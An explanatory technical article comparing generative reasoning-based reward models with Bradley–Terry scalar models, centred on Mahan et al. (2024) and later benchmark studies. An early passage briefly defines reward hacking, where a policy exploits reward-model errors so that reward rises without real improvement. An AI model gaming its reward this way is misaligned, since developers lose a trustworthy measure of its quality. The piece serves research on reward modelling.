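# Do generative reward models with reasoning generalize better than Bradley–Terry models? The finding of Mahan et al. (2024) and later tests

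## How reward models score answers, with and without written reasoning

A reward model judges how good a response is. Developers use reward models to train language models, or to pick the best of several outputs, when quality depends on things no simple rule can check, such as whether an explanation is clear or a refusal was warranted. The long-standing type is the scalar reward model, a language model adapted to return one number for each response. Generative reward models are newer and give their judgment as text, sometimes after written reasoning.

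*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) reported that a language model trained to reason in writing before choosing the better of two answers was about as accurate as standard scalar models on data like its training data, and more accurate on unfamiliar data. Assessing that claim requires knowing how each kind of model turns human preferences into a judgment, and what counts as unfamiliar.

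### From preference pairs to a single score

Developers usually sample two responses to the same prompt from a language model that already follows instructions, show both to a human annotator and record which one the annotator prefers. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin et al., 2024) mentions variants in which annotators can declare a tie, mark the strength of a preference or rank four or more answers at once. The result is a set of triples, each containing a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The labels are noisy, and on some older preference test sets, disagreement between annotators caps accuracy at 60 to 70%. Language models can supply labels more cheaply, but their labels may not align well with what people prefer.

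Researchers use the trained reward model to train another language model, called the policy. Training pushes the policy towards responses with high reward, usually with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. The policy can therefore learn to exploit the reward model's errors. Reward hacking occurs when the policy's reward rises but its responses do not improve by the standard the reward was meant to represent.

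Most scalar reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

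Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. To build the model, developers take a language model, add a linear layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the whole so as to minimize the average of this loss over the preference pairs, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the model gives the chosen response a score of 2.0 and the rejected one 1.2. The difference is 0.8, so the model predicts the annotator's choice with probability 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. If the annotator had chosen the other response, the predicted probability of that choice would have been 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Training reduces the loss by raising the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's.

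The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 102.0 and 101.2 give the same probability as any other pair 0.8 apart. Bradley–Terry scores therefore rank responses but don't set a level at which a response counts as good. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) names this as a main weakness of the approach because it gives developers no reliable threshold for accepting an answer.

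### Preference as a choice between two tokens

A generative judge needs no extra layer. Its prompt contains the question and both answers, marked A and B, and asks which is better. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the probabilities of "A" and "B" already express a preference. To use that preference as a reward, Mahan and colleagues invert the Bradley–Terry formula. If $p$ is the probability that a response $y$ beats a fixed reference response $y_{\text{ref}}$, then

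$$r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}}) = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The right-hand side is the log-odds. If a judge gives "A" a probability of 0.75 and "B" 0.25, the log-odds are $\log 3$, or about 1.10. A Bradley–Terry model would need the same gap between its two scores to express that preference. Developers can therefore use a judge in a training pipeline designed for scalar rewards.

The correspondence holds for any one pair but can fail across several. Suppose a judge prefers A to B with probability 0.75, and B to C with probability 0.75. In a Bradley–Terry model the score gaps add, so A scores 1.10 above B and 2.20 above C, and must beat C with probability 0.90. A pairwise judge can instead prefer C to A with probability 0.75, forming a cycle. No set of single scores can reproduce that cycle, because A's score would have to exceed B's, B's exceed C's, and C's exceed A's.

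Whether it is useful to represent a cycle depends on what caused it. Three annotators with different priorities can produce a cycle by majority vote even if each of them is consistent, and a pairwise judge can represent that result. A cycle can also be an error. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), lists such cycles among the drawbacks of pairwise judging because they make an overall ranking unstable.

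The judge reads both answers together and can compare them point by point, while the Bradley–Terry model scores each answer alone, so its scores must be on a consistent scale across responses. Joint reading helps most when two answers are close in quality. It also requires more model calls. Ranking 16 candidates takes 16 calls to a scalar model, but 120 comparisons if a judge compares every pair. Joint reading also introduces position bias, a tendency to favor an answer because of its position in the prompt. The common remedy is to run each pair in both orders.

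A reward model can read responses in pairs, answer in tokens and write out its reasoning, but these three features need not go together. A comparison table in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* shows that PairRM reads two responses at once but outputs a numerical score, while CLoud writes a critique but then scores a single response. A test that compares a reasoning judge with a Bradley–Terry model changes all three features at once, so a difference in their performance does not by itself show that the reasoning is responsible.

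### Kinds of judge and ways to train them

An untrained judge, widely known as LLM-as-a-judge, is an off-the-shelf language model prompted to judge answers. Mahan et al. (2024) instructed the model to be impartial, consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, ignore the order and length of the answers, and explain itself briefly before giving a verdict. Because the model has not been trained on the annotators' preference data, its judgments may differ from theirs.

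Developers train an answer-only judge on those data to output "A" or "B" with no explanation. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, so a probability of 0.69 again gives a loss of 0.37. The objective is close to that of a Bradley–Terry model, but the probability comes directly from the judge's token prediction. Mahan and colleagues call this judge GenRM.

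A reasoning judge, called CoT-GenRM (for "chain of thought"), learns to write out its reasoning before its verdict. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) describes this as two draws. The model first samples reasoning given the prompt and both answers, then samples a verdict given the prompt, the answers and the reasoning. Unlike an answer-only judge, a reasoning judge needs reasoning to train on, but preference data record only which answer won, not why. Developers have to take the reasoning from the model itself or from another model, and they can use the data to check only whether it ended in the right verdict, so bad reasoning that reaches the right verdict passes the check.

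Because a reasoning judge samples its text, it can reach different verdicts on the same pair. A developer can therefore sample several judgments and take the majority verdict, as Mahan and colleagues did with 32 samples. The share of votes can also stand in for the token probability, so 24 of 32 votes for answer A give a probability of 0.75 and a reward difference of 1.10. Voting reduces random errors from sampling, but on a pair where most of the judge's samples are wrong, it makes a wrong final verdict more likely.

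Two general training methods recur in this literature. Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, works on pairs of texts, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

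This is the Bradley–Terry loss with a log-ratio of probabilities in place of the score and a constant $\beta$ that sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference model. DPO can train a policy, with a judge deciding which of two answers is preferred. It can also train the judge itself, in which case the preferred text is reasoning that led to the correct verdict and the rejected text is reasoning that did not.

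Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that does not need ready-made pairs. The model produces a group of outputs for one prompt, and each output receives a reward. The algorithm then computes a weight for each output by subtracting the group's average reward from the output's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. For example, a judge might write eight judgments of the same pair, with a reward of 1 for each correct verdict and 0 for each wrong one. If six are correct, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct judgment gets a weight of about 0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. If all eight are correct, every weight is zero and the pair does not contribute to the judge's training. Older methods such as Proximal Policy Optimization train an additional model to estimate the expected reward, whereas GRPO uses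 the group's average.

### Familiar and unfamiliar test data

The simplest test of a reward model is its static accuracy, the share of response pairs in a fixed test set for which it picks the response labelled as better. The test is in-distribution if the pairs come from the same source as the training data, typically a portion that the developers held back, and out-of-distribution if they come from elsewhere.

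The survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues separates several ways that test data can differ from a reward model's training data. The responses may come from a model with a different style, the questions may be harder or differently phrased, or the whole subject may be new. In one experiment that the survey reports, a reward model was right 72.3% of the time on prompts and responses similar to its training data. Its accuracy fell to 70.3% when the researchers translated the prompts into other languages, and to 65.7% when they replaced some words in the responses with random ones. In another study, a model trained to check mathematics did reasonably well on physics and chemistry but much worse on psychology and history. How well a reward model generalizes therefore depends on its training set and on how the test data differ from it.

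Much of this work, including the experiment in Mahan et al. (2024), uses RewardBench (Lambert et al., 2024) to test reward models on unfamiliar data. The benchmark consists of pairs of responses in four main categories. Its pairs have a checkable reason why one response is better, such as a bug or a factual error in the other, which avoids some of the noise in ordinary preference labels.

| Category | Pairs | Chosen against rejected responses |
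|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | Answers from stronger against weaker chat models, or with higher against lower ratings |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Answers with similar ratings, and trick pairs in which the rejected answer looks good but misses the instruction |
| Safety | 740 | Refusals against harmful answers, and helpful answers against needless refusals |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct against faulty mathematics (447), and working against buggy code in six programming languages (984) |

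A scalar model is correct on a pair if it gives the chosen response the higher score, and a pairwise judge is correct if it picks that response. Random guessing scores 50%. Within the Reasoning category, mathematics and code carry equal weight, although they have different numbers of pairs. The categories vary widely in difficulty. The model at the top of the original leaderboard scored 96.9% on Chat and 76.8% on Chat Hard, where several others in the top twenty did no better than chance. The categories also differ in how closely they resemble any given training set. For example, the Chat pairs are more similar to general chat data than the code pairs are.

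RewardBench scores are less informative now than they were in 2024. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, compared 31 open reward models and found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, scores on seven newer benchmarks did not consistently improve. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* leaves RewardBench out of one of its averages because test material is known to have leaked into training data.

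### Three positions

Mahan and colleagues argue that trained reasoning carries over to new tasks. They claim that a judge that learns from preference data through its own reasoning is as accurate as a Bradley–Terry model on familiar prompts and more robust on unfamiliar ones.

Other researchers attribute much of the gap to data, training recipe and scale. Liu, Zeng and colleagues blame the brittleness of existing reward models mainly on narrow or poorly checked preference data. They report that models trained on better data with only the Bradley–Terry loss outperform generative ones. *Think Twice* (2025), whose own model reasons in two rounds, adds that reasoning is not enough without sufficient scale.

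Raychev and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2024 paper, argue that accuracy on a fixed set of pairs does not determine which judge will train the better policy, because the policy's answers change as it learns.

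## The 2024 experiment and the case for trained reasoning

Mahan and colleagues expected an untrained judge to perform better on unfamiliar data than a scalar model, so they started with one and used preference data to correct it while keeping its ability to reason in words. They built every model in the comparison from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's eight-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model. Differences between the judges therefore can't come from the starting model, but the results may not hold for larger models or other model families.

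### Four ways to learn from one pair

In one example from the paper, a user asks for the names of two animal species that live in the ocean. Answer A is "Dolphin and shark." Answer B is a sentence that names sharks, whales and dolphins. A is better because the user asked for two. The untrained judge picks B, crediting it with more detail under several headings. Suppose a developer has this pair in a training set, with A labeled as the better answer.

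Answer-only training simply raises the probability of the token "A". Nothing in it tells the judge why A is better.

STaR-SFT adds reasoning. It borrows its procedure from *STaR* (2022), which introduced the Self-Taught Reasoner: a model writes out its reasoning on a problem, a filter keeps the attempts that reach the right answer, and the model trains on those. SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, which means training a model to reproduce given texts. If $r$ is the reasoning and $I$ the verdict token, the loss on each text that passes the filter is

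$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi(r \mid x, y_1, y_2) - \log \pi(I \mid x, y_1, y_2, r)$$

On the ocean pair, the filter drops an explanation that ends in "B" and keeps one that notes that the user wanted two species. *STaR* had warned that many poor explanations pass such a filter when the decision is binary, because a judge that guesses at random is right half the time.

STaR-DPO also uses the explanations that the filter would drop. It applies the loss from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) to whole judgments, explanation and verdict together. Mahan and colleagues' formula for this loss lacks the leading minus sign, presumably a misprint, since minimizing the loss as written would push the judge towards the wrong verdicts. They set $\beta$ to 1. At the start the judge and the reference model are identical, so the loss is 0.69. Once training has raised the log-probability of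 the right explanation by 0.5 and lowered that of the wrong one by 0.3, the loss is 0.37. STaR-SFT can only make good explanations more likely, while STaR-DPO also makes the "more detail is better" argument that misled the untrained judge less likely.

In the rationalizer method, a model is told which answer won and asked to explain why. The judge is then trained on that explanation followed by the verdict, with the same loss as STaR-SFT. Every explanation ends in the right verdict, so no samples are discarded. *STaR* used this step only for problems that the model had failed, whereas Mahan and colleagues trained a separate judge on such explanations. The drawback is that the judge has to imitate explanations written with knowledge of the answer, without having that knowledge itself.

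STaR-SFT and STaR-DPO need only labels, not worked solutions or a stronger model. In *Generative Verifiers*, from about the same time, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) also trained verifiers that reason about mathematics, but according to Mahan and colleagues, the training relied on full reference solutions.

### Training data and baselines

Mahan and colleagues ran the comparison twice, with different training sets. UltraFeedback has 61,000 pairs on general instruction following. UltraInteract has multi-step problems in mathematics, code and logic, some of which require tools. They tested each judge on held-out pairs from its own training set and on RewardBench, the only outside benchmark in the study. The paper's stated aim is to match human preferences, but an AI model labeled UltraFeedback. Accuracy on its held-out pairs therefore measures agreement with that model, and reflects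 human preferences only to the extent that the model does.

The STaR judges were trained in three rounds, each on a separate third of the training pairs. In each round, the latest version of the judge generated reasoning for the new pairs and then trained on it, so the training reasoning stayed close to the judge's current output. At test time, each reasoning judge generated 32 judgments per pair, and the majority vote was its final verdict.

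The baselines were a Bradley–Terry model and PairRM, which reads both answers together and outputs a scalar. Both used a single learning rate, the same one used for the answer-only and STaR judges, and the paper does not mention a search for better settings.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar pairs

The table gives accuracy in percent. A dash marks a score that the paper does not state as a number.

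| Judge | UltraFeedback, held out | RewardBench after UltraFeedback | UltraInteract, held out | RewardBench Reasoning after UltraInteract | Other RewardBench categories after UltraInteract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with reasoning | 67.8 | 77.8 | 68.8 | 76.6 | 78.0 |
| Bradley–Terry | 73–74 | — | about 94 | below 50 | — |
| PairRM | 73–74 | — | about 94 | — | — |
| Answer-only | 73–74 | 78.9 | — | 70.8 | — |
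| STaR-DPO | 73.9 | 81.9 | 90.2 | 87.2 | 75.0 |

After training on UltraFeedback, all the strong methods perform similarly on pairs like those in the training data. STaR-DPO scores highest on RewardBench, three points above the answer-only judge. Reasoning made a much larger difference before training. The untrained model scored 77.8% on RewardBench with reasoning and 60.6% when it had to answer immediately. (The paper also reports 75.2% for the reasoning version and does not explain the difference.) Training the answer-only judge on labels therefore gave it most of the benefit that reasoning had provided.

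Most of the remaining three points seem to come from Safety. The answer-only judge did about as well as STaR-DPO on Chat, Chat Hard and Reasoning. On Safety, STaR-DPO reached 91.0%, while the best of the models that don't reason reached 81.8%. The answer-only judge therefore trailed by at least 9.2 points on Safety, which accounts for at least 2.3 points of the overall difference if the four categories count equally. Mahan and colleagues note that reasoning-based judges generally did well on Safety. Some of that skill may therefore have come from Llama's original instruction tuning, in which case STaR-DPO preserved it.

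The results are more striking for the models trained on UltraInteract. On pairs from UltraInteract itself, STaR-DPO scored 90.2%, about four points behind the scalar models. On RewardBench's Reasoning category it scored 87.2%, over ten points better than the untrained judge, while the answer-only judge fell below the untrained one and the Bradley–Terry model scored below 50%. This is the best evidence in the paper that trained reasoning carries over, because what STaR-DPO learned from UltraInteract helped it judge pairs from a different source, which was not true of the models that fit UltraInteract better.

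RewardBench's Reasoning pairs come from a different source than UltraInteract, but both cover mathematics and code. Chat and safety were new subjects for these judges, and training on mathematics and code made STaR-DPO slightly worse at them. It scored 75.0%, against 78.0% for the model without training. STaR-DPO still generalized better than the scalar models to these subjects, but only in the sense that it lost less accuracy. On these numbers, a developer who needed a judge for an entirely new subject would have done best to skip the training.

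### How large the gap to Bradley–Terry was

The abstract reports an advantage over Bradley–Terry models of "between 10-45%" on unfamiliar data. This appears to be a relative gain rather than a difference in percentage points, because the abstract's other ranges match the reported scores only as relative gains. Those ranges are improvements over the untrained judge of 9–31% on familiar data and 2–6% on unfamiliar data. On familiar data, STaR-DPO's final scores of 73.6% and 90.2% are 5.8 and 21.4 points above the untrained judge's, or 9% and 31% in relative terms. Its final RewardBench scores of 82.6% and 79.2% are 6% and 2% higher, in relative terms, than the untrained judge's 77.8%.

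Dividing those two RewardBench scores by 1.10 and 1.45 gives Bradley–Terry scores of about 75% after training on UltraFeedback and 55% after training on UltraInteract, so the gaps are about 7.5 and 25 points. Both scores fit the paper's description, which places the Bradley–Terry model below the answer-only judge's 78.9% after UltraFeedback and below chance on Reasoning after UltraInteract.

The 82.6% in this calculation is the third-round score in the paper's appendix. The main text gives 81.9%, which matches the second round. Using 82.6% instead of 81.9% raises the lead over the answer-only judge from 3.0 points to 3.7, which makes little difference to the argument.

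A Bradley–Terry score of 75% was weak even for a model of this size. *ReasonGRM* (2025) lists a scalar model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, at 92.5% on RewardBench, about ten points above STaR-DPO. That model learned from different data, and leaked test items may have raised scores on this benchmark, so its result can't replace the controlled comparison. But it does show that the scalar design wasn't what limited the baseline to 75%. Better tuning might also have helped. The Bradley–Terry model learned its task, scoring about 94% on held-out UltraInteract pairs, but the experiment doesn't show whether a different learning rate or training length would have preserved more of its general ability.

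### Where the reasoning comes from

Writing out reasoning is not enough to make a judge generalize, since STaR-SFT and the rationalizer both did so and neither did well. The next table gives final-round accuracy in percent for all three kinds of trained reasoning, with a single judgment per pair and with a vote over 32 judgments.

| Training set | Method | Held out, 1 sample | Held out, 32 votes | RewardBench, 1 sample | RewardBench, 32 votes |
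|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | STaR-SFT | 66.1 | 67.4 | 75.5 | 77.1 |
| UltraFeedback | Rationalizer | 71.2 | 73.2 | 67.6 | 69.5 |
| UltraFeedback | STaR-DPO | 72.1 | 73.6 | 79.2 | 82.6 |
| UltraInteract | STaR-SFT | 78.1 | 80.1 | 70.5 | 72.0 |
| UltraInteract | Rationalizer | 90.4 | 90.8 | 58.2 | 58.2 |
| UltraInteract | STaR-DPO | 85.6 | 90.2 | 74.4 | 79.2 |

On UltraFeedback, STaR-SFT scored almost the same as the untrained judge. On UltraInteract, it improved from 68.8% to 80.1% on familiar pairs, but its RewardBench score fell below the untrained judge's. The weak filter that *STaR* warned about is a likely reason. Raychev and colleagues later found a similarly small benefit from STaR in a smaller model that judged short stories. STaR raised its accuracy only from 60.0% to 60.7%, while GRPO, which also learns from wrong verdicts, raised it to 83.2%. The contrast between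 reasoning that worked and reasoning that failed seems to be what matters.

The rationalizer's results count more heavily against the idea that reasoning itself generalizes. It matched STaR-DPO on familiar pairs from both training sets, but scored only 69.5% and 58.2% on RewardBench, well below the untrained judge. With successive rounds of training on UltraInteract, its RewardBench score fell from 68.6% to 61.4% and then 58.2%, while its accuracy on familiar pairs kept rising. The Bradley–Terry model showed much the same pattern, even though the rationalizer, unlike that model, writes a full explanation for every judgment.

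Mahan and colleagues suggest that the trouble comes from training the judge on explanations written with the verdict already known, which differ from what the judge would write unaided. The judge can learn to imitate such explanations on familiar pairs, but on new pairs its reasoning drifts away from anything it saw in training. They offer this as a hypothesis, and the learning rate is another possible explanation. The rate listed for the supervised rationalizer is twenty times that of the other judges, which could by itself make a model forget more of what it knew.

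A further experiment gave the hypothesis mixed support. The judge was trained with STaR-SFT on UltraFeedback, but another model supplied the reasoning for the first round. When that model was GPT-4, the judge scored 69.6% on RewardBench after the first round and 78.3% after two more rounds on its own reasoning. A judge trained on GPT-4's reasoning throughout reached only 70.5%. These results fit the hypothesis. But when the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct supplied the first round, the judge started at 77.1% and fell to 68.8% and then 63.4% as it trained on its own reasoning. Mahan and colleagues call this "somewhat worse generalization", which understates a drop of nearly 14 points. The paper gives one result per condition, so some of the difference may be chance, but learning from its own reasoning was evidently not enough to make the judge generalize well.

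### How much of the lead came from voting

STaR-DPO's headline scores come from a vote over 32 written judgments per pair. With one judgment, the version trained on UltraFeedback scores 79.2% on RewardBench, against 78.9% for the answer-only judge, which produces a single token. Nearly all of its lead over that judge therefore came from voting. Without voting, its lead over the Bradley–Terry model shrinks from 7.5 points to about four.

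Voting matters less to the UltraInteract result, where it adds 4.8 points to STaR-DPO's overall RewardBench score. STaR-DPO leads the answer-only judge by 16.4 points on Reasoning. The paper doesn't report single-judgment accuracy by category, but voting could explain that lead only if almost all of its gain fell on Reasoning.

Mahan and colleagues count voting as a benefit of the approach, with some justification. Sampling an answer-only judge's verdict 32 times adds nothing, because its full probability is already available in one step, whereas a reasoning judge can use extra computation to improve its accuracy. It is less clear how reliably it does so. Voting barely helped the rationalizer trained on UltraInteract, which suggests that its verdicts hardly varied between explanations. *Think-RM* (2025) reports that pooling several lines of reasoning often fails to help on nuanced tasks.

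Voting also takes the most compute in policy training, where reward models are used most. Training can require a judgment on every pair of answers the policy produces, and generating 32 explanations for each pair would be a heavy burden. Raychev and colleagues, who found only modest gains from voting, used one judgment for each order of the two answers when they trained policies. Mahan and colleagues did not train a policy with any of their judges, and left reward hacking to future work.

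## Whether reasoning, output format or training explains the advantage

Mahan and colleagues' best judge differed from their Bradley–Terry model in other ways besides reasoning. Other experiments change fewer features at a time, which makes it easier to see where the advantage comes from.

### Reasoning verifiers for mathematics

The closest parallel appeared in August 2024, two months before Mahan and colleagues' paper. Zhang and colleagues trained verifiers, which judge whether a single solution is correct. Their simplest generative verifier reads a problem and a solution, followed by the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" Its score is the probability of the token "Yes". The reasoning version first checks the solution step by step. The final score is an average over 32 written checks $v_1, \dots, v_{32}$:

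$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=1}^{32} P(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v_i)$$

In one example, a man replaces a $60 cable package with Netflix at $10 and two other services that cost $10 each, with 20% off the pair. The proposed solution overlooks the word "each", prices the pair at $8 instead of $16, and concludes that he saves $42 instead of $34. A scalar verifier scored this solution 0.999, while the reasoning verifier found the mistake and scored it 0.0015.

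Zhang and colleagues trained their reasoning verifiers on written checks generated by Gemini 1.0 Pro, keeping only those that ended in the right verdict. That filter alone would have let through many poor checks, as *STaR* had warned, so they also gave Gemini a reference solution while it wrote them. The reference could be any model's solution that reached the correct final answer. The verifiers, built from smaller Gemma models, were not given the reference.

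This resembles the rationalizer in Mahan et al. (2024), which generalized poorly, since in both cases the model writing the explanations had information that the judge would not have. Yet these verifiers did generalize to harder problems, probably because a worked solution helps the model find the actual error, while a verdict alone only indicates which side to argue for. If so, having extra information does not by itself explain the rationalizer's failure.

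The main test measured how many problems a fixed generator solved when a verifier picked the best of its sampled solutions. After training only on grade-school mathematics, the reasoning verifier raised the share of problems solved on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, from 28% to 44.6%. The 28% appears to be the generator's success rate without a verifier, so the increase is little help in comparing the two kinds of verifier. The results on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, allow that comparison. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

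| MMLU subject | No verifier | Scalar verifier | Reasoning verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| College mathematics | 47.6 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9 | 50.0 | 53.5 |

In abstract algebra, the scalar verifier alone provides 12.1 of the 15.6 points gained, and reasoning adds the other 3.5. The advantage of reasoning is larger on the subjects furthest from the training problems. On MATH, the reasoning verifier needed about five candidate solutions to match the scalar verifier's result with 32.

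The token format contributed little. Without reasoning, the generative verifier was only comparable to the scalar one or slightly better. Both generative versions, unlike the scalar verifier, were also trained to write correct solutions, which improved their verification. But the version without reasoning had this training too and still gained little over the scalar verifier, so most of the lead must come from the written checks. A single check was enough to beat the scalar verifier on college mathematics, so averaging was not essential.

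This is good evidence that reasoning helps a judge with harder versions of a task it was trained on, but weaker evidence about preferences. The scalar baseline was a classifier that labeled each solution correct or incorrect, not a Bradley–Terry model trained on pairs, and all the mathematics tests had checkable answers.

### The output format without reasoning

For general preferences, output format seems to matter more. After training on UltraFeedback, Mahan and colleagues' answer-only judge beat their Bradley–Terry model on RewardBench by about half as much as STaR-DPO did.

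In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) found a larger gap between answer-only and scalar models. They trained a scalar model and an answer-only judge from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same general preference data. The scalar model scored higher on familiar pairs (69.3% against 66.8%), but the answer-only judge scored higher on RewardBench (80.0% against 74.1%), where it led in all four categories by roughly five to eight points. A three-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

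The loss function cannot account for much of this. Let $d$ be the raw score that the judge gives the correct token minus the one it gives the wrong token. The answer-only loss is then $-\log\sigma(d)$, which has the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss. Wang and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which treats the wrong answer as having a small probability $\epsilon$ of being right. The loss becomes

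$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(d) + \epsilon d$$

The extra term discourages overconfidence. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the loss is lowest at $d = \log 9$, or about 2.2, where the judge is 90% confident. Adding this term alone raised the answer-only judge's RewardBench score only from 80.0% to 80.7%.

The answer-only judge still differs from a Bradley–Terry model in two other ways. It reads both answers together, and it uses the language model's existing token outputs instead of a new layer. Wang and colleagues suggest that fitting two answers and an instruction into one sequence makes the training task harder and so discourages overfitting. If they are right, the benefit comes from reading the answers jointly.

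An experiment in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) helps separate the two, because both kinds of reward model it compares read one response at a time. One kind has a linear layer and is trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. The other gives the probability of "Yes", as in Zhang and colleagues' simplest verifier, and writes no reasoning. The researchers trained each kind from six language models with one to eight billion parameters, on either 2,000 chat pairs from UltraFeedback or 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a mathematics dataset. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

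| Training data | Test data | Linear layer | Yes/No token |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75.2 | 71.4 |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 66.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 61.6 |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1 | 97.9 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8 | 91.8 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 56.3 |

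These results only partly agree with *GRAM*. After chat training, the scalar model is again better on familiar pairs, but the token model has no advantage on unfamiliar ones. After mathematics training, the token model does better on chat and code, though at 56.3% it is not far above chance. It does worse on mathematics from another source. A token output therefore doesn't reliably improve generalization by itself, so joint reading is the more likely explanation for the gap in *GRAM*. This is tentative because *GRAM* also used 200 times as many training pairs.

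Razin and colleagues offer an account of what a scalar model learns. Suppose that training changes only the final linear layer, and write $h(x,y)$ for the vector with which the language model represents a prompt and response internally. A training step on one pair then changes the score of some other response $\bar{y}$ to a prompt $\bar{x}$ in proportion to

$$\big\langle h(\bar{x},\bar{y}),\; h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l) \big\rangle$$

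The score rises if the new response's vector is more closely aligned with the chosen response's vector than with the rejected one's. Paraphrases usually have similar vectors, so what the model learns about one wording carries over to another. But the direction that separates correct from incorrect mathematics may not separate good chat answers from bad ones, and in the table the scalar model falls to chance on chat.

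Mahan and colleagues' Bradley–Terry model fell below chance on RewardBench's Reasoning category after training on UltraInteract. In the experiment above, Razin and colleagues' scalar models, trained only on mathematics, scored 98.8% on RewardBench's mathematics pairs and 60.4% on its code pairs, or about 80% when the two are weighted equally, as RewardBench does. The comparison is rough because these scores come from samples of 200 shorter pairs, but it suggests that the below-chance result had more to do with the particular training set or recipe than with scalar models in general.

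### Better data for scalar models

Training on relevant data can matter more than the type of judge. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) trained Bradley–Terry and generative models on 43,827 human preferences between Reddit stories. Both kinds reached 78% on held-out comparisons, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge without this training, reached 73%. The generative format brought no gain on this task, which has no answer key for checking judgments. But the test stories came from the same source as the training stories, so the tie fits Mahan and colleagues' finding for familiar data and doesn't show how the two kinds compare on unfamiliar data.

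Skywork-Reward-V2 provides further evidence for the importance of training data, at a much larger scale. Liu and colleagues assembled 40 million preference pairs and curated 26 million of them, over 400 times as many as UltraFeedback contains. They trained eight scalar models on the data, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The 8B model ranked first among open reward models on all seven benchmarks, and even the 1.7B model beat the best earlier 70B model on average. The benchmarks covered general preferences, factual correctness, safety and resistance to stylistic bias.

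This is hard to reconcile with the idea that scalar models are inherently brittle, but it is compatible with the narrower claim that a reasoning judge generalizes better from the same data. With a training set that large, few ordinary test pairs are unfamiliar, so high scores across many benchmarks may reflect coverage more than generalization. The scalar models also depend partly on generative ones, because Liu and colleagues used language-model judges, guided by human labels, to curate data on that scale.

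*Think Twice* (October 2025) makes the opposing case with a comparison that leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2. The comparison includes RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model detects subtle errors and ignores differences in style. The table shows some of the paper's results, in percent.

| Model | Type | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 95.1 | 70.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 92.5 | 70.1 |
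| JudgeLRM-7B | Reasoning | 75.2 | 64.7 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-32B | Reasoning | 91.4 | 79.1 |
| J1-Llama-70B | Reasoning | 93.3 | 82.7 |
| BR-RM-Qwen-8B | Reasoning, two rounds | 91.0 | 85.0 |
| BR-RM-Qwen-14B | Reasoning, two rounds | 92.1 | 85.9 |

The ranking of the two types depends on the benchmark. The 70B scalar model has the highest RewardBench score in the comparison but trails the 14B reasoning judge by 15 points on RM-Bench. The closest match in size and model family is between that scalar model and J1, which was trained to reason by reinforcement learning. J1 scores 1.8 points lower on RewardBench and 11.8 points higher on RM-Bench. This is the best evidence here against the claim that scale and data are enough. However, the two models learned from different data, and the older scalar models in the table had no training set comparable to Skywork-Reward-V2's.

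*Think Twice* concludes that reasoning brings clear gains only in models above 14 billion parameters. JudgeLRM-7B fits this, since it does worse than the 8B scalar model on both benchmarks. But size can't be the whole explanation, because BR-RM-Qwen-8B, one of the paper's own judges, beats the 70B J1 on RM-Bench. BR-RM started from Qwen3, whose models can already reason before answering. The starting model and training method probably matter at least as much as parameter count.

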